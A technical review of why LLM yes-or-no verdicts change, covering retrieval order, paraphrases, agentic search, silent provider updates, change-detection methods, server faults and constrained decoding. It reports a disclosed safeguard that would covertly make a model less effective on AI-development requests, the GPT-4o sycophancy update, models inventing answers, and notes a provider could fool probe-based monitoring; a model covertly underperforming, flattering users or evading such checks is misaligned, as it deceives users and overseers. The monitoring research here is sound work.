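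These rates describe attempts to produce a wrong answer and are not flip rates for an ordinary reordering. Random shuffling did much less damage, lowering total accuracy by 0.6 to 5.7 points across three question sets for six existing methods meant to improve a model's use of retrieved text. Neither measurement gives the flip rate for a random shuffle, which is at least as high as these accuracy losses.

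To reduce the effect, the researchers ran each training question with the passages in all 120 possible orders and recorded the model's hidden state just before it answered. States that led to the same answer tended to form clusters, so the researchers could generate one answer per cluster instead of 120. If some orders led to a right answer and others to a wrong one, they trained the model to prefer its most common right answer. This training cut the success rate of rearrangement from 50.8% to 28.3% when the answer passage came first, but only from 85.5% to 72.6% when it came fourth. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 52.3%.

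An operator who can't train the model could sort the retrieved passages by document number before putting them in the prompt. A swap in the ranking would then leave the prompt unchanged, as long as the same passages came back. But the best passage would no longer come first, which was the safest position in this experiment.

### Separating the search from the answer

When a reworded question gets a different answer, the search may have supplied different passages, or the model may have reacted to the wording. Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, separated these causes. They used a language model to write five paraphrases of each question. In one test, they retrieved five Wikipedia passages separately for each paraphrase. In the other, they gave every paraphrase the passages retrieved for the original question.

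They measured the overlap between two sets of passages by dividing the number of passages in both by the number in either. Two lists of five that share three passages score 3/7, or 43%. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B with deterministic decoding. Another model judged whether the answers agreed.

| Question set | Overlap of passages | Answers agree, each paraphrase with its own passages | Answers agree, same passages for all | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, paraphrases |
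|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 56.0% | 55.0% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 28.0% | 25.9% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% | 8.0% | 8.3% |

Using the same retrieved passages each time removed about half of the disagreement on TriviaQA and a quarter of it on HotpotQA, so a perfectly stable search would not have made these systems stable. As in Ning and Li's audit, passage overlap was a weak predictor of answer agreement, since TriviaQA had the lowest overlap and the highest agreement. Accuracy again changed little.

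An operator can use the same method to find out why a decision flipped after an index update. The operator reruns the case on the new system with the old passages, several times if the answers vary. If the old decision returns, the new passages caused the flip; otherwise, something else has changed.

Hamman and colleagues also found it hard to write fair paraphrases. Their language model turned "What nationality was Person X?" into a question about the person's ethnic background, which can have a different answer. For short-answer questions, they therefore showed the model the correct answer while it wrote the paraphrases. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 36.4% on these paraphrases and 27.4% on those written without the answer, so using the latter would have made the system look much less robust than it was.

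The researchers then trained the model by rewarding answers that resembled its answers to other paraphrases of the same question. They also rewarded accuracy when a reference answer existed. On TriviaQA, with passages retrieved separately for each paraphrase, agreement between answers rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and accuracy rose from 56% to 77%.

### When the model decides whether to search

Some systems let the model make a yes-or-no decision about whether to search. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, collected two human rewrites for each of 600 questions and recorded whether a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose to search when given each version. At least one of the two rewrites flipped the decision in up to 55% of cases, depending on the question set, though a single rewrite would flip it less often.

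Sampling was not the main cause of the flips. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the flip rate was 44.6% at temperature zero and between 42.7% and 45.5% at higher temperatures. Jang and colleagues did not subtract a noise floor from these rates, so some flips could still be the kind of noise that persists in reasoning models at temperature zero.

A different decision about searching doesn't always change the answer, but accuracy also fell. Spelling errors lowered one system's accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6% on questions that require several facts. Human rewrites also lowered accuracy on most question sets. Jang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to later searches that drift away from the question. In one example, the system had to compare the directors of two films. Its first two searches were almost the same for both wordings, but with the human rewrite it later searched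 for a Korean director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, an Ethiopian film, and missed the evidence.

The rewrite in that example also changed the question. The original asked which film had the director who was born earlier, while the rewrite asked who was born first, which calls for a person instead of a film. Replies were scored against the original answer, so a correct reply to the rewrite could have been marked wrong. The annotators were told to preserve the meaning, but some of the measured loss probably comes from changed questions.

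### Repeated runs of a system that directs its own search

An agentic retrieval system lets the model decide what to search for, how many searches to run and when to stop. These choices can vary even when the question and the document collection stay the same. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a deployed system that answers questions about software products. They ran 739 questions ten times each, and for every question they knew one documentation page that contained the answer.

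The system found the known page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page in at least one of ten runs for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten for only 50.9%. So for almost a fifth of the questions, it found the page in some runs but not in others. Some of the runs that missed the page may still have produced a correct answer from another page.

Ten runs give 45 pairs of answers per question, or 33,255 pairs in total. A language model judged that 8,092 of them, about 24%, did not convey the same answer. Gupta and colleagues looked for the first step at which the two runs in each pair differed. In 43.9% of these pairs the first difference was in the searches, and in 20.1% it was the number of searches the system launched at the start. For one question about usage reports, one run began with four searches and another with three.

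Another 1,454 pairs gave different answers although their search records looked the same. Most of these answers differed in completeness or in unclear ways, but 185 pairs contained contradictory facts. In one pair, one answer was that users cannot reset a production sandbox (a separate copy of the software's environment), and the other was that they can. A yes-or-no question on that point could have received either answer. The researchers looked for contradictions only among pairs with matching searches, so 185 is a minimum for the whole set. Searches with very similar wording also counted as matching, and these may have returned different passages.

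Measuring the noise floor of an agentic system like this requires repeating the whole process, including the searches. Ning and Li could store and reuse the retrieved documents because their searches always returned the same results. Reusing stored documents with an agentic system would leave out the largest source of variation that Gupta and colleagues found.

Searching only once may suit yes-or-no decisions better than agentic search. The single-search version of the system found the known page in 61.8% of runs, about as often as the agentic version. Its answers were much less complete (74.4% against 97.0%), but the retrieved documents supported more of its statements (95.7% against 82.9%). GPT-4o assigned the completeness and support scores, and nobody checked them against human judgments. Completeness matters less when the output is one word, so the extra searches may add variation without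 much benefit. Gupta and colleagues suggest fixing choices such as the number of searches in advance, but they have not tested whether this makes the answers more stable.

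## Model updates by the provider

A verdict can also change when the operator sends the same prompt again, because the provider may have altered the model since the last request. Customers usually know the model only by its name, which covers far more than the weights (the numbers learned in training).

### What can change behind one name

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe a hosted model as a service that the provider assembles for each request from weights, system prompts, misuse filters, settings, software and hardware. Providers update these parts on separate schedules, often without changing the model's name. For the shop's claim checker, the effects could be as follows:

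| What changes | Example | Possible effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the provider trains the model further or substitutes another | the margin can move on any case |
| System prompt | the provider adds an instruction to keep answers short | the model receives different text along with the claim |
| Default reasoning effort | the default drops from "high" to "medium" | the model writes less reasoning before it answers |
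| Numerical precision | the provider stores the weights in fewer bits | mostly borderline cases flip |
| Routing | some requests go to servers with a different configuration | identical requests can get different verdicts |
| Safety filters | a filter starts to catch questions about toxicology | another model answers, or the checker gets no verdict |
| Hardware | the provider moves the model to a new type of chip | rounding changes, so borderline cases can flip |

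Changes to weights and system prompts have both caused public incidents. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to training that overemphasized users' short-term approval, and reversed the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so users could not tell which version they were using. In the same year, the Grok model on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

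A change that affects only some requests is easy to mistake for random variation. Suppose that 10% of requests go to a misconfigured server, where 10% of verdicts are reversed. The fault then reverses 1% of all verdicts. When a tester repeats the same input, the fault affects only some of the runs, so it looks like a slight increase in random variation.

### Pinned names and system fingerprints

Developers usually guard against such changes by pinning a model version. To see how much stays the same under a pinned version name, Ristea and Mavroudis studied OpenAI's system fingerprint, a code that represents the server's configuration. OpenAI returned this code with each response from one of its older interfaces, and its documentation advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change.

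Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 11,600 fingerprints for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account every time, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random generator). The results for four of the names were:

| Model name | Type | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | alias | 223 | 7.2% |
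| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | pinned | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | pinned | 37 | 18.8% |

The probability that two randomly chosen responses have the same fingerprint is at most the proportion of responses with the most common fingerprint. At least 81% of pairs therefore had different fingerprints, even for the model name in the table whose fingerprint varied least. An operator who repeated a test whenever the fingerprint changed would be testing almost constantly. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface does not include it.

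Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even a pinned model name does not lead to one consistent configuration. They call this drift within a single nominal model and distinguish it from a provider replacing one model with another. But they studied the codes, not the answers, and OpenAI does not publish exactly what the codes cover. A code could change just because a different server, running the same weights, handled the request.

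In earlier data, from June to December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the token probabilities of the pinned gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A pinned name may well fix the model's weights while the servers running it change. The fingerprints are therefore good evidence that something can change under a pinned name, but weak evidence that verdicts change.

### Tracking log-probabilities from outside

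Customers can look for changes themselves by comparing a model's outputs at different times. Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap way to do this, called log-probability tracking.

The researchers send the single letter "x" as a prompt and ask for one token. The interface returns the token and the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. These vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request, for example ten times, and collect another ten responses later. If a token is missing from one response, they give it the lowest log-probability in that response, since its true value cannot be higher.

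Next, they average each token's log-probability within each period. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the periods,

S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|,

where n is the number of different tokens and a_i and b_i are token i's averages before and after. If one token goes from −0.20 to −0.50 and the only other one from −1.70 to −0.93, the differences are 0.30 and 0.77, and S is 0.535.

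A permutation test shows whether chance could explain a value this large. The researchers pool the 20 responses, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of ten and recalculate S. If nothing has changed, the real split should look like any random one. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.535, the p-value is 0.003, which is strong evidence of a change.

To measure sensitivity, they made 58 altered copies of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They altered some copies by training them further, on as little as one example, and others by deleting weights or adding random noise to them. They compared their method with two others. One compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Model Equality Testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025), compares whole answers.

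In the table, the detection score is the probability that a method gives a higher statistic to a randomly chosen altered copy than to an unaltered model compared with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5. The cost is for testing once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Detection score (95% confidence interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
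| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap substantially, so it is uncertain whether log-probability tracking detects changes better overall than the algebra questions, but it costs far less. It was also better at finding the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one in a thousand of a model's weights, while Model Equality Testing needed about half of them to be missing.

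Model Equality Testing works much like the Snapshot Compatibility Audit of document collections. The version in this comparison collects 50-token answers to 25 prompts and measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where their tokens differ. Its statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, depends on how much more similar answers are within each period than between periods. In the audit's notation, the square of this statistic is 2(w − c). For a yes-or-no answer whose probability of "yes" moves from p to q, the square is therefore 2(p − q)², which is twice the excess disagreement.

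Sampling whole answers adds a lot of noise, so this test needs many requests to detect small changes. But it doesn't need token probabilities, and it covers more than the first token. Gao and colleagues designed it for a slightly different purpose, to check whether an endpoint (a model as offered by one provider) serves the model the provider claims. They compared hosted Llama models with the weights Meta had released and found that 11 of 31 endpoints differed.

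### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then used log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers. They sent a request to each endpoint every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses.

For this they replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 consecutive responses with the next, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The stricter rule was sensible because, with about 1.7 million comparisons, a test with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would have raised about 1,700 false alarms even if no provider had changed anything.

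They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, which works out at one per endpoint every 14 months. Some of the results by provider were:

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of tracking, all endpoints together | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |

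Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chauvin and colleagues point out that users might have expected these models to be the most stable. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which explains part of the count, but the rate of change also differed between endpoints. OpenAI's and xAI's own endpoints had one suspected change in 9.7 years of tracking, while the others had 36 in 33.1 years, about ten times the rate. When one company trains a model and another hosts it, customers can't tell what the host is running by downloading the weights.

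Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers asked several providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 appear twice, on the free and the paid version of the same model.

The method also has limitations. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens, which makes the test more expensive. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the letter "x" and return stored results.

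### A detected change is not a flip

None of the 37 detected changes shows that a decision flipped. The statistic S gives every returned token the same weight, including tokens with almost no chance of being chosen, while a yes-or-no verdict depends only on the gap between two of them. On Chutes, one endpoint began returning different tokens with the same probabilities as before, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text to tokens. This counts as one detection, as does the change on Crusoe, another provider, where a different token became the most likely.

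Changes too small to reach the threshold can also reverse decisions. Suppose a tester tracks 20 tokens on a yes-or-no prompt, and an update lowers the log-probability of "yes" by 0.1 and raises that of "no" by 0.1. If the other 18 stay the same, S is only 0.01, a hundredth of the threshold in the field study. But the margin m falls by 0.2, which is enough to reverse any greedy "yes" whose margin was below 0.2 before the update.

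Prompting with the letter "x" also cannot detect a change that depends on the topic, such as a new safety filter for questions about toxicology. Monitoring of this kind is therefore useful mainly for deciding when to rerun the actual cases. The verdicts may have changed even if the monitoring detects nothing.

### Inputs on the boundary between two answers

A tester can detect small changes in a model even when its interface returns only text, by choosing prompts for which two different answers are almost equally likely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs and the method Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT).

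The mathematics explains why near-ties are so sensitive. If only two tokens have any probability, the strength of the signal in one sample comes to

P(1 − P) × d² / T²,

where d is the amount by which the update moves m, T is the temperature, and P is the probability of the first token at that temperature. At an exact tie, P(1 − P) is always 0.25, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes the signal 100 times as strong. At m = 1, the same step pushes P so close to 1 that the signal becomes about 43 times weaker. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal grows without limit for ties and vanishes for everything else.

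Finding border inputs requires no knowledge of the model. The researchers send many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then run each of these 50 times to record how often each answer occurs. Later, they sample each prompt three more times and measure the total variation distance between the old and new frequencies. An update usually breaks the tie between the answers, so one of them disappears.

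One prompt with three samples is not enough to tell whether a model has changed, because if two answers are equally common, all three samples will be the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. B3IT therefore averages over five prompts. On altered copies of nine open models, it had a detection score of 0.90, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

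Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tested. A border input for one model was more likely to be one for the same model at another provider, but this barely helped predict whether it would be one for other models. The experiment with random pseudo-words had a similar result.

The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The provider Together AI recorded the cause of one in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026 it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who did not read the changelog would have kept requesting a model with seven billion parameters and received answers from one with 14 billion. Two other changes, both on endpoints for DeepSeek-V3-0324, may reflect a similar substitution, but this is a guess based on the timing.

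Eight changes in 23 days amount to 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The second study used mostly cheap endpoints, a more sensitive method and a much shorter period, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers now change models more often. B3IT is also less representative of ordinary decisions than log-probability tracking, because it deliberately uses cases where the margin is near zero. It can therefore detect a change too small to flip any other decision.

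### Comparing verdicts before and after an update

Testing whether an update flips decisions requires running the same cases on both versions. The best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On one yes-or-no task, deciding whether a given number is prime, the first version of the paper reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

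In a reply the same year, *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor attributed this apparent sharp drop in mathematical ability to a shift in the model's default answer. They pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model with no mathematical ability would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime".

Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of composite numbers. On the new set, accuracy was 84% in March and 51% in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score about the same as the June version, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The March score is harder to explain this way. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to.

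The distinction would have made little difference to a company that relied on the verdicts. By the formulas from the shop example, a fall from 84% to 51% means that at least 33% of the verdicts flipped, and possibly as many as 65%. But the distinction matters for the repair, because an operator can sometimes correct a shifted default by moving the threshold or changing the prompt, which would not restore a lost ability. The episode also shows that a test set can mislead when every case in it has the same correct answer.

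In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, a case study of classifying comments as toxic or not, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) found that updates to a hosted model could lower accuracy and change which prompt worked best. A company that compares two versions using its existing prompt is therefore using a prompt tuned for the old model, which may not suit the new one. The comparison is a fair test of what happens if the provider changes the model overnight, but it may underestimate how well the new model could perform with a different prompt.

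Both studies cover models from around 2023, and their results don't measure how current models behave. Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so their results do not show that a pinned version changes in secret.

### Negative flips

Image recognition researchers had already found that a model that is better overall can be worse on particular cases. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan, Xiong and colleagues use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and its replacement gets wrong.

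Negative flips can be common even when an update improves accuracy. If the old version is right on 90% of cases, the new one is right on 92%, and their errors are independent, then 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% of the verdicts will change from right to wrong and 0.10 × 0.92 = 9.2% from wrong to right. Accuracy rises by two points, but 16.4% of the verdicts change. Fewer change when the two versions share many of their errors, as versions of one model usually do.

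A provider can train a new model to produce fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues train the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old one got right, so that it is less likely to copy the old one's errors. Customers cannot train a hosted model this way, but they can count the flips. To do so, they need the old model's verdict on each case, and repeated runs of both versions to measure how often verdicts change when the version stays the same.

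### Server faults at Anthropic in 2025

Outside monitoring can detect a change, but usually only the provider knows what changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September of that year.

The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. If this also applies to repeated checks, a second run could agree with the first only because both went to the wrong server.

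How often the error occurred depended on where the customer bought access. The affected share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A test of Claude Sonnet 4 on one platform would therefore have been a poor guide to how the model of the same name behaved on another.

The second fault gave high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. A checker that accepts only "true" or "false" would reject most answers containing such tokens.

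The third fault is the most troubling for yes-or-no decisions. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected some requests to two other models. In December 2024, Anthropic had found a related fault that occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and the company's workaround had hidden the deeper problem.

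A large decision margin does not protect against this kind of fault. If "true" has a probability of 98% and the server discards it, the answer will probably be "false". Rounding, compression and most retraining cause small shifts that mainly reverse borderline decisions, but a bug in the last step can reverse clear ones just as easily. Anthropic does not report how many short answers the fault changed.

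Anthropic's own evaluations missed all three faults, and the company began investigating only after user complaints increased. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake in a long answer. A model can't do this when its answer is a single word. Another reason is that the evaluations were noisy. Initially, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, so even if that server had reversed a fifth of its verdicts, a test with 1,000 cases would have contained fewer than two additional errors. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

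The report is strong evidence about causes because Anthropic could inspect its own servers, but it can't show how often such faults occur, since providers decide which incidents to publish.

### Changes in the software around the model

In April 2026 Anthropic published a second report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, after complaints about its programming tool. Here the weights stayed the same, and so did the API, the interface that developers' own programs use. The problems came from three changes in the software between the user and the model:

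| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from "high" to "medium" | 4 March to 7 April | shorter waits, but users found the tool less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions after an hour without activity | 26 March to 10 April | a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model lost track of its reasons |
| Instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | worse programming |

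Anthropic made the first change deliberately and explained it in a message in the product, but most users kept the new default. While complaints were still coming in, Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers could not change the setting in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, its tool for office work.

Testing can miss a harmful edit, as it did with the third change. Anthropic tested the new instruction for several weeks and found no decline. It later removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a drop of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that evaluation scores each task as pass or fail and the drop is in percentage points, at least 3% of the tasks went from pass to fail.

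A customer who used "Opus 4.6" through Claude Code could therefore have met all three changes, while another who called the API with fixed settings in the same week saw none of them. Research run through Claude Code could also be affected. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran their clinical test that way, although the model they identified, Haiku 4.5, is not among those that Anthropic lists as affected.

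### Safeguards that depend on the request

The changes described so far applied to everyone who used a certain product or reached a certain server. A safety filter can also change the system between requests, depending on the topic.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, says the two models have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards. One of them concerned requests for help with developing advanced language models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a passage that said Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests, without making this visible to the user or handing over to another model. The same passage, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists methods that include altering the prompt,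 steering the model's internal state and applying a small amount of extra training.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Because the affected traffic is so concentrated, the effect on a particular customer could be large. If those organisations each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have affected around 30% of their requests. They probably send more than average, which would make the share smaller.

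After strong criticism, Anthropic reversed the policy within days. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," the company said in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic was apologizing for making the safeguard invisible. It had disclosed the safeguard in the system card, but users could not tell when it was active. Since the reversal, Fable 5 visibly hands such requests to an Opus model, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology.

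Even when the provider discloses a switch, several models can answer under one name. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, blocked requests about biology currently go to Opus 5 and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The apps show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The filters also check files, search results and other material that the model reads. A company could therefore add a toxicology report to its document collection and find that a different model answers a question it has asked many times.

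On the API, Fable 5 switches models only if the developer has configured this. A blocked request returns a stop reason with status code 200, which normally indicates success, so a program that checks only the status code could fail to detect that the verdict is missing.

The filters also change. On 6 August 2026 Anthropic updated the biology filter in its apps and on its own platform. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms were due to get the update later. Until they did, the same question to "Claude Fable 5" could get an answer from Fable 5 on one platform and from Opus 5, or no answer, on another.

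## What a format check shows about a decision

A program that requires "true" or "false" can catch a missing verdict by checking the form of each response. Many developers prevent malformed responses with constrained decoding, which limits the model to tokens that keep its output valid. A valid response can still give the wrong verdict, or a different one when the input, retrieved documents or model version changes.

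### How masking produces a verdict

The developer supplies a schema, which describes the permitted output. At each step, the decoding software works out which tokens the schema allows next, sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking), and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of an allowed token s as

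P_C(s) = P(s) / Z,

where Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens before masking.

Suppose the shop's model has to fill in the field "supported" and gives "true" a probability of 0.11, "false" 0.09 and all other text 0.80. Z is 0.20, so masking raises "true" to 0.11/0.20 = 0.55 and "false" to 0.45. Either answer passes the format check. Greedy decoding returns "true", but with sampling, two runs disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5%).

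Masking doesn't change the margin. The odds of "true" against "false" are 11 to 9 before and after, so m stays at 0.20 and the case was already borderline. Masking does hide Z, because a model that gave "true" 0.55 and "false" 0.45 from the start would produce the same output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls Z the feasible mass and uses it to explain how much masking distorts the model's probabilities. The distortion in one step, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is −ln Z, which is 1.61 in this example and zero if the model puts all its probability on allowed tokens.

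The other 0.80 may belong to a sentence such as "The documents do not say", or to a preamble that ends in "false". In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) let models answer freely, and some added bullet points or began with "Answer:". If the interface returns the unmasked probabilities, an operator can record Z and, when it is low, read what the model writes without a mask. Comparing only the scores of two labels, as Du did with fact-checking claims, hides the same information, because one label is always chosen even if the model would have generated something else.

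Masking can reverse the verdict when an answer has more than one token. Suppose the schema allows only "supported" and "not supported". The model gives "supported" a probability of 0.10 and "not" a probability of 0.30, but after "not" it gives "supported" only 10% and "enough information" the other 90%. As a complete answer, "supported" is more than three times as likely as "not supported" (0.10 against 0.03). But the decoder masks one token at a time, so it chooses "not" and can then finish only with "supported". In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call masking myopic because it ignores where an allowed token leads. Adding "not enough information" to the schema would solve the problem in this example.

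### Tests of whether the format changes the verdict

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt and the required format stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer. Masking divides the correct answer's probability by numbers no greater than one, so it cannot fall. If "false" is correct in the shop's example, its probability rises from 0.09 to 0.45.

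The proof treats a malformed answer as an error, just like a wrong verdict. In the shop, a malformed answer could go to a member of staff, whereas the wrong answer, "true", sends the reply to the customer. Masking raises the probability of this wrong answer from 0.11 to 0.55.

Asking for a format seems to affect answers more than enforcing it. Lee and colleagues compared free-text answers to mathematics, science and logic problems with answers in JSON and three other formats. In open models, 24.1% of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when the prompt asked for a format, and 25.9% when masking also enforced it. Some of these changes may be noise. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

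Most of the recent closed models lost little or no accuracy, but GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points when the decoder enforced XML. It barely changed when the prompt only asked for XML. By contrast, *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Cook and Song's experiment is closer to a yes-or-no decision because the answers are short labels. Their models classified 9,975 claims from the FEVER fact-checking dataset as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The table shows how often constrained decoding corrected or introduced an error, as a percentage of all claims:

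| Model | Plain label, corrected | Plain label, introduced | JSON, corrected | JSON, introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.13 | 0.19 | 32.25 | 35.92 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 7.62 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Masking had little effect when the models answered with plain labels. When they answered in JSON, it had almost no effect on the largest Gemma model but introduced errors on 7.62% of claims for the smallest. For Llama 3.2 1B, correctness changed on 68% of claims, while accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. The JSON figures do not isolate the effect of masking, because the software also wrote the opening of the JSON object in the constrained runs. In both formats, an unreadable answer that became correct counts as a correction.

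Replacing the labels with single tokens such as letters lowered accuracy by three to six points on average across five classification datasets. A developer who replaces "true" and "false" with "A" and "B" to simplify parsing should therefore retest the system. For this reason, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats the prompt, schema, decoder and validator as one system, and stores the raw output along with the parsed answer.

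### What valid output makes possible

A valid format keeps the program from crashing or silently skipping a case. It also makes flips easy to count, because a tester can compare two values instead of deciding whether "yes, with some exceptions" means the same as "mostly". Recent models often follow a requested format without masking. In Cook and Song's tests, 0.22% of unconstrained answers from Gemma 4 E2B had format errors, compared with 0.01% from the 31-billion-parameter version.

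An interface is even more useful if it returns token probabilities along with the valid label. Cook and Song compared confidence scores by measuring the probability that each gives a right answer a higher score than a wrong one. A bare label gives no basis for ranking answers, so its probability is 0.5. The probability was 0.57 for counting how many of ten sampled answers agreed, and about 0.76 for token probabilities from constrained decoding.

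A format can also show abstentions if it includes a third value, such as "insufficient evidence". In the shop's example, suppose that 0.30 of the 0.80 probability outside "true" and "false" belongs to that answer. With all three answers allowed, Z is 0.50, and the rescaled probabilities are 60% for "insufficient evidence", 22% for "true" and 18% for "false".

Some models invent an answer even when the format offers a third value such as "insufficient evidence". Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models social media posts with the number of replies but no reply text, and asked about the reaction. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, in none when the JSON format allowed "insufficient evidence", and in all 40 trials when the format required a sentiment. The nine open models invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials even when "insufficient evidence" was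 allowed.

Usman then ran five of the open models with masking that permitted "insufficient evidence". In 200 trials, the models never used that option or left a field empty when doing so would have kept them from inventing a value. An operator should therefore test a third value on cases that lack evidence, and on answerable cases to check that the model doesn't abstain too often.

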